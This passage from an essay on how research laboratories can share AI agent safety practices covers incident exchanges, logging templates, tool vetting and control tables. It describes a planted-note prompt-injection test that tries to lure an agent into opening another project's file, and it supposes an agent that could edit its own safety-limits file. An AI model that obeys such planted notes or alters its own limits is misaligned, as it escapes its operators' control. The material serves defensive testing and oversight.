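Copied settings can cause trouble, however. The Open Source Security Foundation offers sample security instructions that developers can paste into a coding assistant. OpenSSF (2025) warns that irrelevant instructions may lead the assistant to write unnecessary or even incorrect code to guard against attacks that can't happen. It bases the advice on expert opinion and the literature, and invites people to experiment. Written instructions also rely on the model to follow them. A shared configuration is more useful if it includes file permissions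 and network rules, the tests it has passed, and the versions on which those tests were run.

Attack tests are easier to reuse. The US Department of Energy lists agent behaviours that every team should test for, such as opening another project's data, turning a read operation into a write, or continuing past a cost limit. A computing centre could package a test for the first of these as follows.

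1. The centre creates two dummy projects and puts a harmless marked file in the second.
2. It asks the agent to do an ordinary task in the first project, and plants a note there claiming that the task requires the marked file.
3. It runs the task 50 times, restoring both projects after each run.
4. The operating system's log, not the agent's final answer, shows whether the agent opened the file.

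If a centre tests an agent against a planted note 50 times and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. If ten centres run the same test on the same configuration and see no failures in 500 runs combined, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. No small centre would do that much testing alone. But the 0.6% limit applies only to this planted note, and an attacker could write a more effective one.

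Existing tools can automate such tests, but they need checking too. The department notes that one of them, Promptfoo, by default collects usage data and generates some attacks through a service hosted by its vendor. Testing with it could therefore leak a laboratory's confidential material.

Sharing lists of vetted tools would save the most routine work. The department tells each project to keep a list of approved tools, servers, skills and models, pin their versions, and review them again before every update. If 40 laboratories each spent three hours reviewing each of the same 30 tools, the reviews would take 3,600 hours in total. If two laboratories reviewed each tool and the others relied on their findings, the total would fall to 180 hours, although every laboratory would still have to decide which permissions to grant.

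But with a shared list, one mistaken approval reaches all 40 laboratories. Red Hat's infected packages had valid records of their origin, so even a careful reviewer might have approved them. The list therefore needs an owner who can withdraw an approval quickly, and each entry needs to name an exact version. Identifying versions is difficult. Palo Alto Networks points out that the lack of a common naming system for models is an obstacle to an "agent bill of materials", a list of an agent's components modelled on the lists that some software makers provide.

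The Genesis Mission's agent card is a partial substitute. According to the US Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data*, the card describes what an agent does, which tools it offers, how it authenticates, and its intended uses, limitations and safety considerations. A scientist could read the card before running someone else's agent. But the card describes the intended design, and a particular installation may not follow it.

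A common logging template would make records from different sites comparable. A good first template would combine the list by Pustozerova and colleagues with the US Department of Energy's logging rule, which covers the model and date, software versions, instructions, tool definitions, permissions, data sources, approvals, refusals, errors and costs. The rule has no separate fields for memory or for messages between agents, although the department tells teams in another rule to record the source of each memory entry. The department also warns against logging secrets and tells teams to assign somebody to read the logs.

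Scientists can already publish much of this in the methods sections of their papers. *New guide* (Aragon, 2026) introduces advice on AI in research software that keeps researchers responsible for understanding, testing and documenting code that AI tools produce. The same principle could extend to agents. The materials scientist's methods section might state that an agent collected the measurements, name the model and the harness with their versions, and say that the agent could read public data and write to one folder. It would also report that the agent ran 60 jobs, used a wrong unit in three of them and once asked for a file outside its folder.

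Readers could use those sentences to judge the results. An administrator could also use them to estimate how often agents fail, because the paper gives the number of both jobs and errors. Authors may leave out embarrassing failures, and a journal's referees can't easily check, so published rates would probably be too low. The rates would still be more useful than a count of accidents with no record of how much work the agents had done.

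### Who runs the exchange, and who has to take part?

Communities that agree to share lessons still have to choose between one central exchange and a separate exchange for each community. A central exchange would receive reports of more incidents. In the earlier model of 40 laboratories, the hazard causes an incident somewhere twice a month, so a central analyst would wait one month on average to see two similar cases. If the laboratories were split into five communities of eight, each community would wait five months. A central body can also pay for a trained analyst, which a small field may not be able to afford.

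A biologist may be more willing to admit a mistake to other biologists than to a central office, and other biologists are more likely to understand what the agent was doing. A central office might file "the agent changed the buffer" under software, when the buffer was a solution in a test tube. It is probably better for each community to collect and check its own reports, then send a short version in a common format to a central analyst. This costs more than purely central or purely local reporting, and it works only if the communities keep to the format.

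The second choice is between confidential and open reports. Confidentiality encourages people to describe mistakes while the details are fresh, and it limits who learns about attacks that work. But a closed network helps only its members, and outside researchers can't check its conclusions. Scientists also build careers on publication, so a doctoral student who finds a flaw may not want to report it to a network that would keep it secret.

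Security professionals handle part of this problem with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely information may be shared. People who receive a "red" item must keep it to themselves, but they may share an "amber" item with others in their organisations who need it. The call for proposals for Trusted CI's October 2026 summit invited talks under both labels, as Diaz-Gonzalez reported. An exchange could label a report amber at first, then publish a version without names or attack text after a fixed period. Without a deadline, reports may stay amber because nobody has a reason to change the label. The exchange could also publish tests and templates with the student's name and a permanent identifier, so that other scientists can cite them. The US Department of Energy already lists such identifiers for its dataset description templates.

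The third choice, whether to make participation compulsory, is the most contentious. Voluntary schemes attract people who want to help and tend to receive more candid reports, but they can fail for lack of members, as the US railroad scheme showed. Research funders and computing centres, unlike most organisers, can make reporting a condition of a grant or of computing time. There is precedent for such conditions, since US institutions with large federal research grants already face security requirements under the presidential memorandum NSPM-33.

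A scientist who fears losing her allocation, however, may decide not to look closely at what her agent did. Compulsory reporting could also produce thousands of forms written just to satisfy the rule. Rules tend to expand, too, and Greenstadt and colleagues object to one university system's plan to require that "AI Risk Officers" approve AI research in advance. They ask who has the expertise for the job, whether a scientist could continue without approval, and what would happen to a field if universities blocked their own research.

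Those are good objections to approval in advance, but they are much weaker against a duty to report afterwards, because reporting doesn't give anybody the power to stop a study. A computing centre could require a short report when an agent reaches another user's data or another institution's systems, and leave the reporting of near misses voluntary. It would also have to promise that a group won't lose computing time just because it sent a prompt, honest report. The owner of the affected data needs that report anyway, and other groups can learn from it once somebody has removed the private details.

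Voluntary guidance is also only useful if people follow it, and there is a little evidence that organisations that do so have better security. Teams from Indiana and Purdue universities used parts of Trusted CI's framework in nearly 200 assessments of local government bodies. Diaz-Gonzalez reports a statistically significant correlation between adopting the framework and using security controls effectively. However, well-run organisations may be better at both, and none of the assessments concerned a research exchange.

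### Do a control room and a biology laboratory need the same rules?

A sceptic could argue that sharing lessons assumes research communities are more alike than they are. A wrong setting in a particle-physics control room might damage a magnet within a fraction of a second, while an agent in a biology laboratory might spend two days carrying out an experiment that nobody should have approved. The two laboratories also differ in their equipment, the laws that apply to them and the people who might want to attack them. Greenstadt and colleagues make a related point, describing an agent's risk as highly dependent on its context.

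The objection is right about thresholds and procedures but weaker for the structure of the controls. The US Department of Energy wrote one set of rules for instruments, experiments and facility equipment, and it lets the people who run the equipment set the numbers. For example, teams must define safe operating limits before testing and enforce them outside the model, but each facility chooses its own limits. The table separates these two kinds of practice, based partly on the department's rules.

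| Practice | What transfers | What needs a local rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Start with read-only access, and enforce limits outside the model | Which data, instruments and services each task needs |
| Equipment limits | Keep interlocks and emergency stops where the agent can't change them | The permitted magnet current, temperature or volume |
| Approval | Show a named person the exact action and its settings | Which actions need approval, and whether there is time to ask |
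| Stopping | Be able to stop the agent without its cooperation | What the equipment should do next |
| Testing | Use a simulation or dry run first, and repeat tests after changes | What the simulation covers, and who screens an experiment for biological danger |
| Reporting | Record the model, harness, permissions and actions in the same fields | Which details to withhold from other laboratories |

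Shutdown procedures would be the most dangerous ones to copy from another laboratory. An accelerator may have an automatic system that quickly puts it into a safe state, but cutting the power to a biology laboratory's equipment could spoil frozen samples or leave a hazardous material in an open container. Both laboratories need a way to cut off the agent, but a biologist has to write the rest of the biology laboratory's procedure.

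How an action is approved also depends on how quickly it must happen. A person can take an afternoon to review a proposed biology experiment, but a control-room operator can't approve a correction that has to happen in milliseconds, so the control system needs a fixed limit instead. If the biology laboratory copied that rule, it would lose the human review it most needs.

Research communities can still learn from each other's incident reports. Suppose operators in the control room discover that their agent could edit the file containing its own safety limits. A biologist who reads their report won't need the magnet current limits, but she can check that afternoon whether her laboratory's agent can edit the file that sets its pump limits.
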